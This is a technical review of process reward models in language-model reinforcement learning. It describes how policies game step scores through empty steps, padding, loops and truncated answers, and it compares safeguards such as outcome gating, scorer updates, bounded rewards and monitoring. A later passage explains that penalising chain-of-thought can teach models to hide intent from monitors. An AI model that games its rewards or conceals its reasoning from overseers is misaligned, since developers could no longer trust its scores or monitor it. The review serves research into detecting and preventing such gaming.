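| Cheng and colleagues | PRM, with the lowest step score as the return | Empty or irrelevant replies | Process reward | Accuracy |
| Tan and colleagues | Language model with a rubric | Long answers that switched to an unrelated exercise | Training reward, to nearly 1 | Accuracy, from 44.0% to 2.4% |

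## Which measures limit the gaming, and what do they cost?

The strongest protection against gaming is to let a checked outcome control when the process score counts. Developers can also update the scorer as the policy changes, limit the reward from a high score, penalise known tricks, or stop training when they see signs of gaming. They can combine these measures with those already described, such as outcome-conditioned centring, minimum and difference rules, and a falling λ. None of them prevents all gaming, and the most effective ones need answers that a program can check.

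### Letting the outcome decide

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, reward a program's reasoning only if the program passes all its tests. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use process scores to choose which answers to train on, but don't add them to the reward. *VeriGate* uses process scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. The source of the training signal therefore depends on the group:

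| Method | Some right, some wrong | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReCode* | Outcomes, plus process scores of the right answers | None | Process scores |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Outcomes of the selected answers | None | None |
| *VeriGate* | Outcomes | Process scores | None |

### Rewarding reasoning only when the code passes

Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to rate the reasoning that a policy writes before its code. A language model wrote reasoning for programming problems, then improved and damaged versions of it, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair. It gives the whole reasoning one score S between 0 and 1. With R = 1 for a program that passes all its tests and R = 0 otherwise, the reward is:

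**total reward = format reward + R + R × S**

In Consistency-Gated GRPO, which an earlier version of the paper called Posterior-GRPO, the format reward is 1 if the response has the required layout. If every program in a group fails but all the layouts are correct, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Fan and colleagues compared this rule with two looser ones over 500 training steps. With plain addition, in which every program received its process score, the average process score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, stagnated. The other rule multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed nine of ten tests kept 90% of its score. It did better than plain addition but worse than the strict rule. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the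 strict rule averaged 58.5% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% without the process score.

The rule adds the work of training the reward model and running it on the policy's answers. It also can't prevent gaming among correct programs, because a policy can attach reasoning that the reward model overrates to a program that works. On 219 hand-checked pairs, the reward model picked the better reasoning only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

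Under any reward of the form R × (1 + λS), including this one, where λ is 1, a policy may also get a higher reward while solving fewer problems if its process score rises enough. Fan and colleagues saw no sign of this in their run, where the process score rose slowly and stayed moderate as performance improved.

### Using process scores to select answers

Ye and colleagues' Process Consistency Filter (PROF) samples more answers than it trains on, for example sampling eight and keeping four. A PRM scores each answer by the mean of its step scores. PROF then keeps equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers where it can, choosing the correct answers with the highest scores. GRPO trains on the kept answers using only their outcomes.

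If six of eight answers are right, PROF keeps the two wrong answers and the two highest-scoring right ones. The other four right answers have no effect on the update. A correct solution that the PRM scores too low therefore loses its reward but gets no penalty. PAPO, by contrast, can give such a solution a strongly negative advantage.

One version, PROF-POS, randomly chooses which wrong answers to keep. The other, PROF-BOTH, is meant to keep the wrong answers with the weakest reasoning, so that training does not penalise sound steps. But the published formula, taken literally, keeps the wrong answers with the highest process scores, because it multiplies each wrong answer's score by −1 and then keeps the lowest results.

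Ye and colleagues tested both versions against GRPO with outcomes alone, and against a reward that added the mean step score with a weight of 0.8. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Outcomes only | Process score added | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
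| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the process score lowered accuracy on all three models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, answers grew steadily longer, which Ye and colleagues attribute to wordy, repetitive steps that raised the average score. PROF avoided this, but PROF-BOTH did not consistently beat GRPO on the LLaMA model, although they claim that both versions did. The PRM was trained on Qwen solutions, so its scores were probably less reliable for LLaMA's. PROF-POS relies less on the PRM and still gained 1.8 points.

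These runs gave PROF eight samples per prompt and GRPO four, so Ye and colleagues also compared the methods at equal compute, counting training on an answer as three times the compute of writing it. GRPO with 16 answers uses 64 units, 16 for writing and 48 for training. If scoring an answer takes as much compute as writing it, PROF uses 56 units when it scores all 16 answers and trains on eight: 16 for writing, 16 for scoring and 24 for training. Ye and colleagues report that PROF still led by almost 2%.

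The filter's effect on reasoning is modest. Claude, used as a judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct answers from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the half with the highest process scores removed 65.9% of these flawed answers, but discarding half at random would have removed 50%. About 18% of the answers kept were still flawed. The judge found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with PROF, compared with 8% for the model trained with GRPO.

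Selection can also bring the gaming back. When Ye and colleagues kept four answers but increased the number sampled from 4 to 16, accuracy rose and then fell. The more answers PROF selects from, the more it favours those that the PRM overrates.

### Using process scores only when every answer is wrong

Groups in which every answer is wrong are common on hard problems. With eight answers per prompt, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had no correct answer for 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One epoch of GRPO only reduced these shares to 39.9% and 78.2%.

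In such a group, *VeriGate* gives each step the sum of its own process score and all later ones. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the update is the same as in ordinary GRPO.

Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups made a large difference. Averaging the reported results for the smaller policy over six benchmarks gives:

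| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 24.8% |
| Summed step scores in every group | 21.7% |
| Summed step scores in all-wrong groups only (*VeriGate*) | 27.8% |
| Product of step scores in every group | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores in all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 20% is an average of relative gains. *VeriGate* scored 3.0 percentage points higher than GRPO with this policy and 1.6 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter one. More than two thirds of the smaller policy's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, averaged 26.6%, so a PRM may not be needed for much of the gain.

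*VeriGate* also reports a test with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. A policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd. The *VeriGate* policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap suggests much less gaming of the training PRM. However, correct answers were about equally rare for both policies, so the higher Math-Shepherd score does not show that *VeriGate* solved more problems.

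When a group has no right answer to check the PRM's scores against, the method relies entirely on the PRM. On a set such as DAPO-MATH, that would be about four fifths of the prompts at the start of training. The PRM's scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder problem sets.

The paper proves that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. But gaming can change the sums unevenly. If a stock phrase adds 0.1 to every step score in a ten-step answer, the first step's sum rises by 1.0 and the last step's by 0.1. Extra steps with positive scores also raise the sum for every step before them, so training still encourages padding.

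### Updating the scorer during training

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the solutions in the PRM's training data. Collecting new step labels throughout training would take a lot of resources. Estimating step values from sampled continuations, for example, takes about ten times as many samples as generating whole answers.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update the scorer with outcome labels instead. Their method, PRIME, builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows how a model trained to judge whole answers can also score steps. The scorer is a language model that gives an answer y the probability π_φ(y). A reference model gives it the probability π_ref(y). The rating of the whole answer is:

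**r(y) = β log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))**

Here β only sets the scale of the ratings. Each model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, given the text before them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

**r(y) = sum over tokens of β log(π_φ(token) / π_ref(token))**

Each term is one token's score, and a step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose β = 1 and an answer has three steps. Compared with the reference model's probability for each step, the scorer's is twice as large for the first, the same for the second and a quarter as large for the third. The step scores are +0.69, 0 and −1.39, so the answer's rating is −0.69.

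During training, the sigmoid function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) converts the rating r into a probability that the answer is correct. A rating of −0.69 gives a probability of one third. If the checker marks the answer right, the cross-entropy loss is 1.10 and the update raises the rating; if it marks the answer wrong, the loss is 0.41 and the update lowers it. One label can't identify the faulty step, but over many answers the scorer can learn which steps occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

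*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes updating the scorer at each iteration. The scorer rates the policy's latest answers, then is trained with the checker's verdicts on those answers as labels. If the policy finds a kind of wrong answer that the scorer overrates, the next updates lower the scorer's rating of such answers.

The scorer needs these updates because the step scores add up to r(y), which differs between answers, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply. The policy can gain from any answer the scorer overrates, until an update corrects the error.

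Cui and colleagues compared a fixed scorer with an updated one by checking how often each rated a right answer above a wrong one. The fixed scorer's accuracy started high and fell as the policy changed, while the updated scorer's accuracy rose. This result supports updating, but the comparison tests only whether the scorer recognises correct final answers, not whether it finds faulty steps. A bad argument that reaches the right answer still gets a positive label. Ye and colleagues similarly object that scorers trained this way do not produce accurate process scores.

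PRIME improved a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark results by 15.1% over the same model before reinforcement learning. That figure includes the effect of the outcome reward, so it does not isolate the effect of the process scores or the updates.

The method requires developers to train and run a second language model alongside the policy. It also needs outcome labels, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that the method applies only to tasks with binary outcomes. When every answer in a group is wrong, the labels push every rating down without showing which answer came closest.

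### Limiting the reward

Developers can also reduce what a policy gains from very high scores, which requires no checked outcome. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied this for reward models that learn from preferences between whole responses. They recommend a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses:

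**reward = σ(r − r_ref)**

Here r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref is the score of a reference model's response to the same prompt. The reward is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when r exceeds r_ref by 2, and 0.993 when it exceeds it by 5. Increasing the difference from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01, so the policy has little incentive to produce responses with extreme scores.

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared Gemma's responses from before and after reinforcement learning, in a test that corrected for length. After one epoch, the policy trained on the raw score won 0.1% of the comparisons, and the one trained with PAR won 70.8%. Rescaling scores by the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave a win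 rate of 0%, probably because the clipping limits rose along with the policy's scores.

PAR needs only one reference response per prompt, but it probably helps less with process scores because many PRM scores already lie between 0 and 1. In the Qwen run of *Reward Under Attack*, a policy reached the maximum score by writing one empty sentence. Limiting the reward still leaves that sentence with a higher reward than an honest attempt that scores below the maximum.

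Fu and colleagues also found that PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. They suggest that PAR helps mainly by keeping the value network stable, and GRPO has no value network. Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo the levelling-off, because it enlarges small differences in reward.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A stronger KL penalty also helped in Fu and colleagues' tests. Raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but increased the share of comparisons that the policy won. This is compatible with Leo Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like early stopping. The penalty restrains useful changes as well as gaming.

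No single coefficient is safe for every task. Gao, Xu and colleagues also used a coefficient of 0.1, but their policy still learned to write empty steps because the summed process scores could grow so large.

Early stopping adds no computation, but the developer has to know when to stop. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, because their policies still won many comparisons around then. In Tan and colleagues' process-only run, that would have been far too late, because the reward kept rising long after accuracy had peaked.

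### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

A developer can train several PRMs and trust a high score only when they agree. Suppose three PRMs give a fluent but false step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The mean is 0.63, the minimum is 0.2, and the mean minus one standard deviation is 0.32. Using either of the last two as the reward gives the step much less credit than using the mean.

This works only if the scorers make different mistakes. If all three overrate fluent writing, they all give it 0.9 and the ensemble offers no protection. Fu and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not remove shared errors. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, PRMs trained on different parts of the same data all failed to detect the agent's decline. By contrast, the two PRMs in *VeriGate*'s test gave very different scores to a policy that had gamed one of them. Combining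 scorers with different training data and labelling methods is therefore probably more useful than combining several copies of one design.

Running several scorers multiplies the compute needed for scoring. WARM avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models into one model, though a developer still has to train them all. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the WARM policy won 60.7% of its comparisons, compared with 0.1% for a single reward model, but it won fewer than the PAR policy.

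Penalising disagreement between scorers, as a sign of uncertainty, also discourages some valid steps, because scorers may disagree about a step that uses an unfamiliar but valid method as well as about one that is false.

### Penalties for loops and unfinished answers

Developers can directly penalise a trick they know about. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this for one competition problem. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117.

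A language model judged which of five milestones each response had reached. The milestones earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with more for later ones so that the policy would not stop early. A correct final answer earned 1 regardless of the milestones, and the near miss 118 earned 0.6. A response then lost 0.3 if it looped without reaching the correct answer, and 0.5 if it did not end with a clearly marked answer. The total reward could not fall below zero.

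Under these rules, a response that reaches the first three milestones earns 0.20, or nothing if it loops. One that reaches all five but gives no final answer earns only 0.10.

The policy's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only correct answers earned a reward. Clay and colleagues did not test the reward without the penalties, so we can't tell how much the penalties contributed. Each milestone also counted only once, so a policy could not earn more by repeating a step. This limit may have prevented loops more effectively than the penalty did.

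The milestones require a worked solution to every training problem, and the penalty works only if the judge detects a loop. Cheng and colleagues' repetition detector, for example, missed some forms of repetition.

PROF uses a cruder safeguard, subtracting 10 from the mean step score of any correct answer with only one step or with 30 or more. This pushes the answer to the bottom of the ranking, which discourages single-step solutions and extreme padding, but not padding that stays below 30 steps.

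### Monitoring for gaming

Training already produces the data for several warning signs, including answer length, the number of steps and the share of answers that reach the length limit. In *VeriGate*'s analysis, wrong answers with high process scores had more words and steps than those with low scores. In Ye and colleagues' run with the process score added, the variety of the policy's token choices fell quickly towards zero as its answers grew longer.

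Answers that stop too early are also a warning sign. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to be confident in their own outputs. Confidence is not a process score, but it can also be gamed. The models learned to truncate their outputs, and late in training they no longer benefited from doubling the length limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. The same increase raised the AIME 2024 accuracy of a model trained on outcomes from 25.2% to 28.6%. Developers should therefore count the answers that lack a final result, because average length can look normal when some answers are padded and others are cut short.

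A change in length is a reason to read a sample of outputs and compare the process score with a measure the policy is not trained on, such as accuracy on held-out problems or the score from a different PRM. The change does not prove gaming, because PROF also increased the number of reasoning steps and its accuracy improved.

Held-out tests can be slow and imprecise. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a single test can't reliably detect a drop of three points. Gaming can also spread before the next test, since it took only a few updates in Cheng and colleagues' mixed run. Checking for changes in length and for unfinished answers takes little compute, so it can be done at every update.

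### Tasks without a checkable outcome

*ReCode*, PROF, *VeriGate* and PRIME all need a checker for every answer used in training. Liu and colleagues' survey notes that such checkers usually depend on problems with known answers, so they are unavailable for much open-ended work, where a process score may be the most detailed feedback a developer can get. PURE also needs some checked answers, but its mixed runs had them for only a tenth of the problems.

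A developer can instead use a language model to judge the final result. The same rules still apply, but a policy that fools this judge also gains access to the process reward. Without a reliable way to check the outcome, the remaining measures are limits on the reward, KL penalties, early stopping, ensembles, penalties for known tricks and monitoring with a second judge. These can slow or reveal gaming, but none shows that a high-scoring answer is good.

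Problems that the policy never solves pose a similar difficulty, even when a checker exists. *ReCode* and PROF avoid gaming on these problems by giving no training signal. *VeriGate* gives a signal, but it comes from a PRM, and every answer the PRM prefers has failed the check.

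## Do process scores improve on outcome reward alone?

Adding a process score has sometimes made training faster and the final policy more accurate. The clearest gains come from scores that measure progress towards success, used together with a checked outcome. However, some developers have tried process scores and gone back to outcome reward alone. DeepSeek trained a large model to reason well using checked answers, and found that the benefits of process reward models did not justify the resources they required.

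### Rewarding progress

The strongest early result in favour comes from Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. They argue that a process score should measure how much a step changes the chance of success, and that a different model should finish the solution. They call this second model the prover:

**progress of a step = prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step**

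If the prover solves the problem 40% of the time before a step and 60% after it, the step's progress is +0.20. The developer estimates these chances by sampling continuations and trains a verifier to predict them. During training, each step's weight is the policy's own chance of success after the step plus α times the progress, where α corresponds to the process weight λ.

The method credits each step only with its own progress, not with the progress of later steps. This provides a signal at each step but loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

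If the policy is its own prover, progress is the policy's chance of success after the step minus its chance before it. The chance before the step is a baseline, so it has no effect on the average update. The chance after the step is what the outcome reward already measures. Adding α times this progress therefore only multiplies the average update by 1 + α, as a higher learning rate would. The added term can still make individual updates less noisy. VinePPO, a method from the same period, estimates the policy's own chances from fresh continuations, and Setlur and colleagues expect smaller gains from it than from a separate prover.

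A very strong prover doesn't help much either, because it can recover from almost any step, and a very weak one fails after almost every step. One way to get a prover of suitable strength is to sample K answers from the policy and keep the best. If the policy succeeds with probability q and a perfect checker picks the answer, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a poor one:

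| Prover | Chance after the good step | Chance after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the two steps most clearly. It also worked better than the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers when Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions with a 2-billion-parameter model.

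The prover and the policy must also benefit from roughly the same steps. Suppose a step leads to a method that the prover handles well and the policy handles badly, so the prover's chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while the policy's falls from 0.3 to 0.2. With α = 1, the step's weight is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so training favours the step even though it currently lowers the policy's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one idealised update. The bound rises when progress varies more among the policy's possible steps, and falls when the prover's and the policy's rankings of those steps conflict.

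They also found that the policy learned only to rephrase the question when the score was a strong prover's chance of success after a step, without subtracting its chance before the step. If the prover solves a problem 95% of the time, it still does so after a restatement, so the restatement earns 0.95 without the subtraction and 0 with it.

### How large was the gain?

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Compared with outcome reward alone, progress scores raised test accuracy by more than 7% for both models, and the 2-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures of more than 6% and five to six times. They report that earlier work gained only 1–2% from automatically labelled PRMs.

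The smaller model was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy overtook it within a few updates. The policies trained with progress scores also kept more variety in their answers. When up to 128 answers per problem were sampled from the 2-billion-parameter policy, the chance that at least one was correct was more than 7% higher after training with progress scores than after training on outcomes alone. With 64 or more samples, the policy trained on outcomes alone did worse on this measure than the model did before reinforcement learning.

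A small artificial task helps to explain the gain. The policy had to write a sequence of ten tokens that contained a hidden sequence of five, and was rewarded only for the complete hidden sequence. Training on outcomes alone was ineffective. Adding exact progress scores, which rewarded partly correct sequences, brought accuracy to 100% in 350 iterations. The scores helped only when the prover's strength was within a limited range.

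Several later methods, including PROGRS and PAPO, have also beaten outcome reward alone on some benchmarks. These results support using process scores in general, but they don't isolate the effect of a separate prover.

### Matching past successes in robotics

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, get their process score from the outcomes of earlier attempts. A robot earns 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. For each situation and action, the method compares how often the pair occurred at that step in successful and failed attempts:

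**reward = outcome + λ × log(frequency in successes / frequency in failures)**

The method clips the logarithm to between −β and β, where the developer chooses β. If a robot made a certain movement in a certain position in 6% of its successes and 2% of its failures, the logarithm is about 1.1. With λ = 0.1 and β = 2, the movement adds 0.11 to the reward. A movement that never occurred in a success subtracts 0.2.

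Real robots rarely repeat exactly the same situation, so Tsao and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the two kinds of attempt apart. If D is the discriminator's probability that a movement came from a successful attempt, log(D/(1 − D)) estimates the logarithm in the formula. They update the discriminator with each new attempt, much as PRIME updates its scorer with new outcome labels.

They prove that a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward if each action always has the same result and the frequencies are exact counts. After the last point that a failed route shares with any recorded success, every step earns the minimum bonus, −λβ. The robot could have copied the recorded success from that point instead, earning at least that bonus at every step plus 1 for completing the task. A failed route therefore can't be the best one when success is possible. This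 bonus isn't potential-based, so the proof has to rely on the structure of the task.

The proof covers only policies that maximise the reward. An imperfect policy can still earn a higher total reward than another that succeeds more often. A discriminator can also be wrong about situations absent from its training data. Tsao and colleagues nevertheless report that the method roughly halved the time needed to fine-tune π₀, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. They also report faster learning on physical robots, including on tasks where training on outcomes alone failed.

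### Why DeepSeek went without a process reward model

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek lists PRMs among its "unsuccessful attempts" and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the training process.

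DeepSeek found process reward models (PRMs) useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It gives no figures for these attempts and cautions that its failures don't show that the approach can't work. It also claims that PRMs inevitably lead to reward hacking, but supports this only by citing Leo Gao and colleagues, who studied scores for whole answers rather than individual steps.

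The stronger evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without a PRM. It used GRPO with one reward for correct answers and another for the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a run of 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. With that much sampling, outcome reward's errors in assigning credit have many chances to cancel out. The result shows that a policy can learn long reasoning without step scores, but DeepSeek published no comparable run with a process score, so we can't tell whether a good one would have reached the same accuracy with fewer samples.

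### Process scores that did not help with deduction

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a broader failure in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two artificial tasks. In one, the models had to work out the price of a restaurant dish from linear equations described in words. Half of these problems lacked an equation needed to find the price, so the correct answer was "Unknown". In the other task, the models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a chain of logical rules.

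GRPO with outcome rewards failed on the price problems. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which gave them an accuracy of exactly 50%. This probably happened because almost all the early training signal favoured "Unknown". Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model was right on 18.9% of the unanswerable problems and 0.7% of the answerable ones. If all problems of the same type had the same success rate, a group of five answers would contain a correct one about 65% of the time for an unanswerable problem, but only about 3% for an answerable one.

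Liu and colleagues tried many versions of a process score. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They gave the final answer an outcome reward, and gave the reasoning either a process reward or a mix of the two. The process scores came from a language model acting as judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the policy's uncertainty about its next token. None of these versions gave a useful training signal on either task with any of the three models.

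Errors in a learned scorer can't be the whole explanation, because one version checked the intermediate values by rule. The policy may have produced too little correct work to reward, while it could still easily earn outcome reward by answering "Unknown". But Liu and colleagues publish no accuracy figures, weights or training curves for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any came to working.

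Adding a correct worked solution to every group was more effective. It raised accuracy on the price problems to 60.6%, 65.7% and 99.3% for the three models. Starting with easier problems also worked for the two larger models. When a policy almost never succeeds, showing it correct solutions may therefore help more than scoring its failed attempts.

### The process score hidden in GRPO

An explicit process score may not be necessary. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO already gives different credit to different parts of an answer when the answers in a group share opening text.

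Suppose a group has four answers. A and D are right, and B and C are wrong. A, B and C share only their first sentence, and D differs from the start. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives A and D an advantage of +1 and B and C an advantage of −1.

The shared sentence appears three times, with advantages of +1, −1 and −1. Each copy follows the same prompt, so the direction that makes it more likely is the same each time. The three contributions add up to −1, or −1/3 per copy. The same figure comes from scoring the sentence by the average reward of the answers that contain it:

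| Text | Answers that contain it | Average reward | Advantage per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | A, B and C | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Rest of A | A | 1 | +1 |
| Rest of B | B | 0 | −1 |
| Rest of C | C | 0 | −1 |
| All of D | D | 1 | +1 |

For the opening, the calculation is (1/3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1/3. GRPO in effect estimates the chance of success after the opening from three continuations, much as Math-Shepherd does by design.

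The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, as in DAPO, and that the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. If each answer's contribution were divided by its length, as in the original GRPO, the copies in A, B and C could have different weights, and their plain average would no longer give the right total. The hidden score can differ from the outcome score only if some of the answers share text token for token.

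Answers in the same group often share an opening. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups lacked this structure. However, a group counts as having it if just two answers share one token more than the others do. The proportion of text that answers shared also grew during training, as the policy's outputs became more alike.

An explicit process score can still be useful despite this result, because the hidden score contains no information beyond the outcomes. The hidden score gives no signal when all four answers are wrong. Once an answer diverges from the others, all its remaining tokens get the same credit, even if only one later step is wrong. If two right answers differ in the quality of their reasoning, the hidden score doesn't reflect that difference.

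The hidden score also estimates the policy's own chance of success. Setlur and colleagues showed that a progress score based on such an estimate adds nothing to the average update. An explicit score can add information from another model, a human label or a reference solution.

Sullivan and Koller also propose λ-GRPO, which divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. (This λ is unrelated to the process weight.) In the example, three answers share the opening, so GRPO pushes it down by a total of 1, although it leads to a correct answer in A. λ-GRPO reduces this push to 1/3. But the policy-gradient formula relies on frequent text appearing more often in the sample, so this correction also changes the objective.

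Replacing ordinary GRPO with λ-GRPO raised a Qwen model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. A Llama model's average rose from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty but fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with it. The Qwen model had scored 51.8% before training, so ordinary GRPO without the penalty made it worse. A process score that beat that run might only be making up for a poor baseline.

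### What developers say they do

Sullivan and Koller say that learned PRMs have seen limited use in reinforcement learning because step labels are expensive and there is a risk of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* fits that description, as it rules out learned reward models for both outcomes and steps in reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek did score the reasoning text in other ways. It added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model tended to mix languages. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. For general requests, one learned reward model scored the helpfulness of the final summary, and another scored the safety of the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

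OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that during reinforcement learning, automated graders do not see the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Such a policy rules out process scores for that reasoning, but a grader could still score visible actions, such as the video-editing agent's turns.

Such a policy is mainly meant to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a chain of thought can contain signs of an intent to misbehave that training discourages in the final output. A monitor can flag these signs. If a process score penalised them, the model might learn to hide them, as Baker and colleagues found. A developer might therefore reject a process score even if it improves accuracy.

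Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning also takes care. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

### When do process scores help?

Process scores have more room to help on longer tasks, but length alone doesn't predict whether they will. In the video-editing experiment, a process score whose weight fell to zero during training helped most on the task that needed the most turns. Robots also act over many steps before they succeed or fail. But process scores brought no benefit on the problems that Liu and colleagues used, which needed chains of about 5 to 15 steps.

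A checkable outcome seems close to necessary for process scores to help, because nearly all the successful methods kept one in the reward. It limits what a policy can gain from misleading steps, but it can't make a poor process score useful. The deduction tasks also had exact answers.

The starting policy must also have some chance of producing good work. Setlur and colleagues began with models already fine-tuned on mathematics. Tsao and colleagues, whose discriminator needs at least a few successes to learn from, began with pretrained robot policies. The 3-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price problems.

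The scorer doesn't have to be stronger than the policy, as the results with the small Gemma prover show, but it has to add information that the outcomes lack and stay useful as the policy changes. Setlur and colleagues know of no automatic way to choose a good prover for each stage of training, and they list this as an open problem. Errors in the learned verifier also limit their method's gains.

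Comparisons of efficiency often leave out some of the compute. The sixfold speed-up on mathematics is measured in iterations of reinforcement learning, which excludes the continuations needed to train the verifier. Suppose outcome reward needs 600,000 samples and the process score cuts this to 100,000. If training the verifier takes another 500,000 samples of the same length, the total is again 600,000, so the process score saves nothing unless the developer can reuse the verifier for other runs. Ye and colleagues' comparison of PROF with GRPO at equal compute is an exception.

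Many of the reported gains also come from a single training run per setting, including those for λ-GRPO and the video-editing agent. Without the KL penalty, λ-GRPO solved 11 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (36.7%), and ordinary GRPO solved 10 (33.3%).
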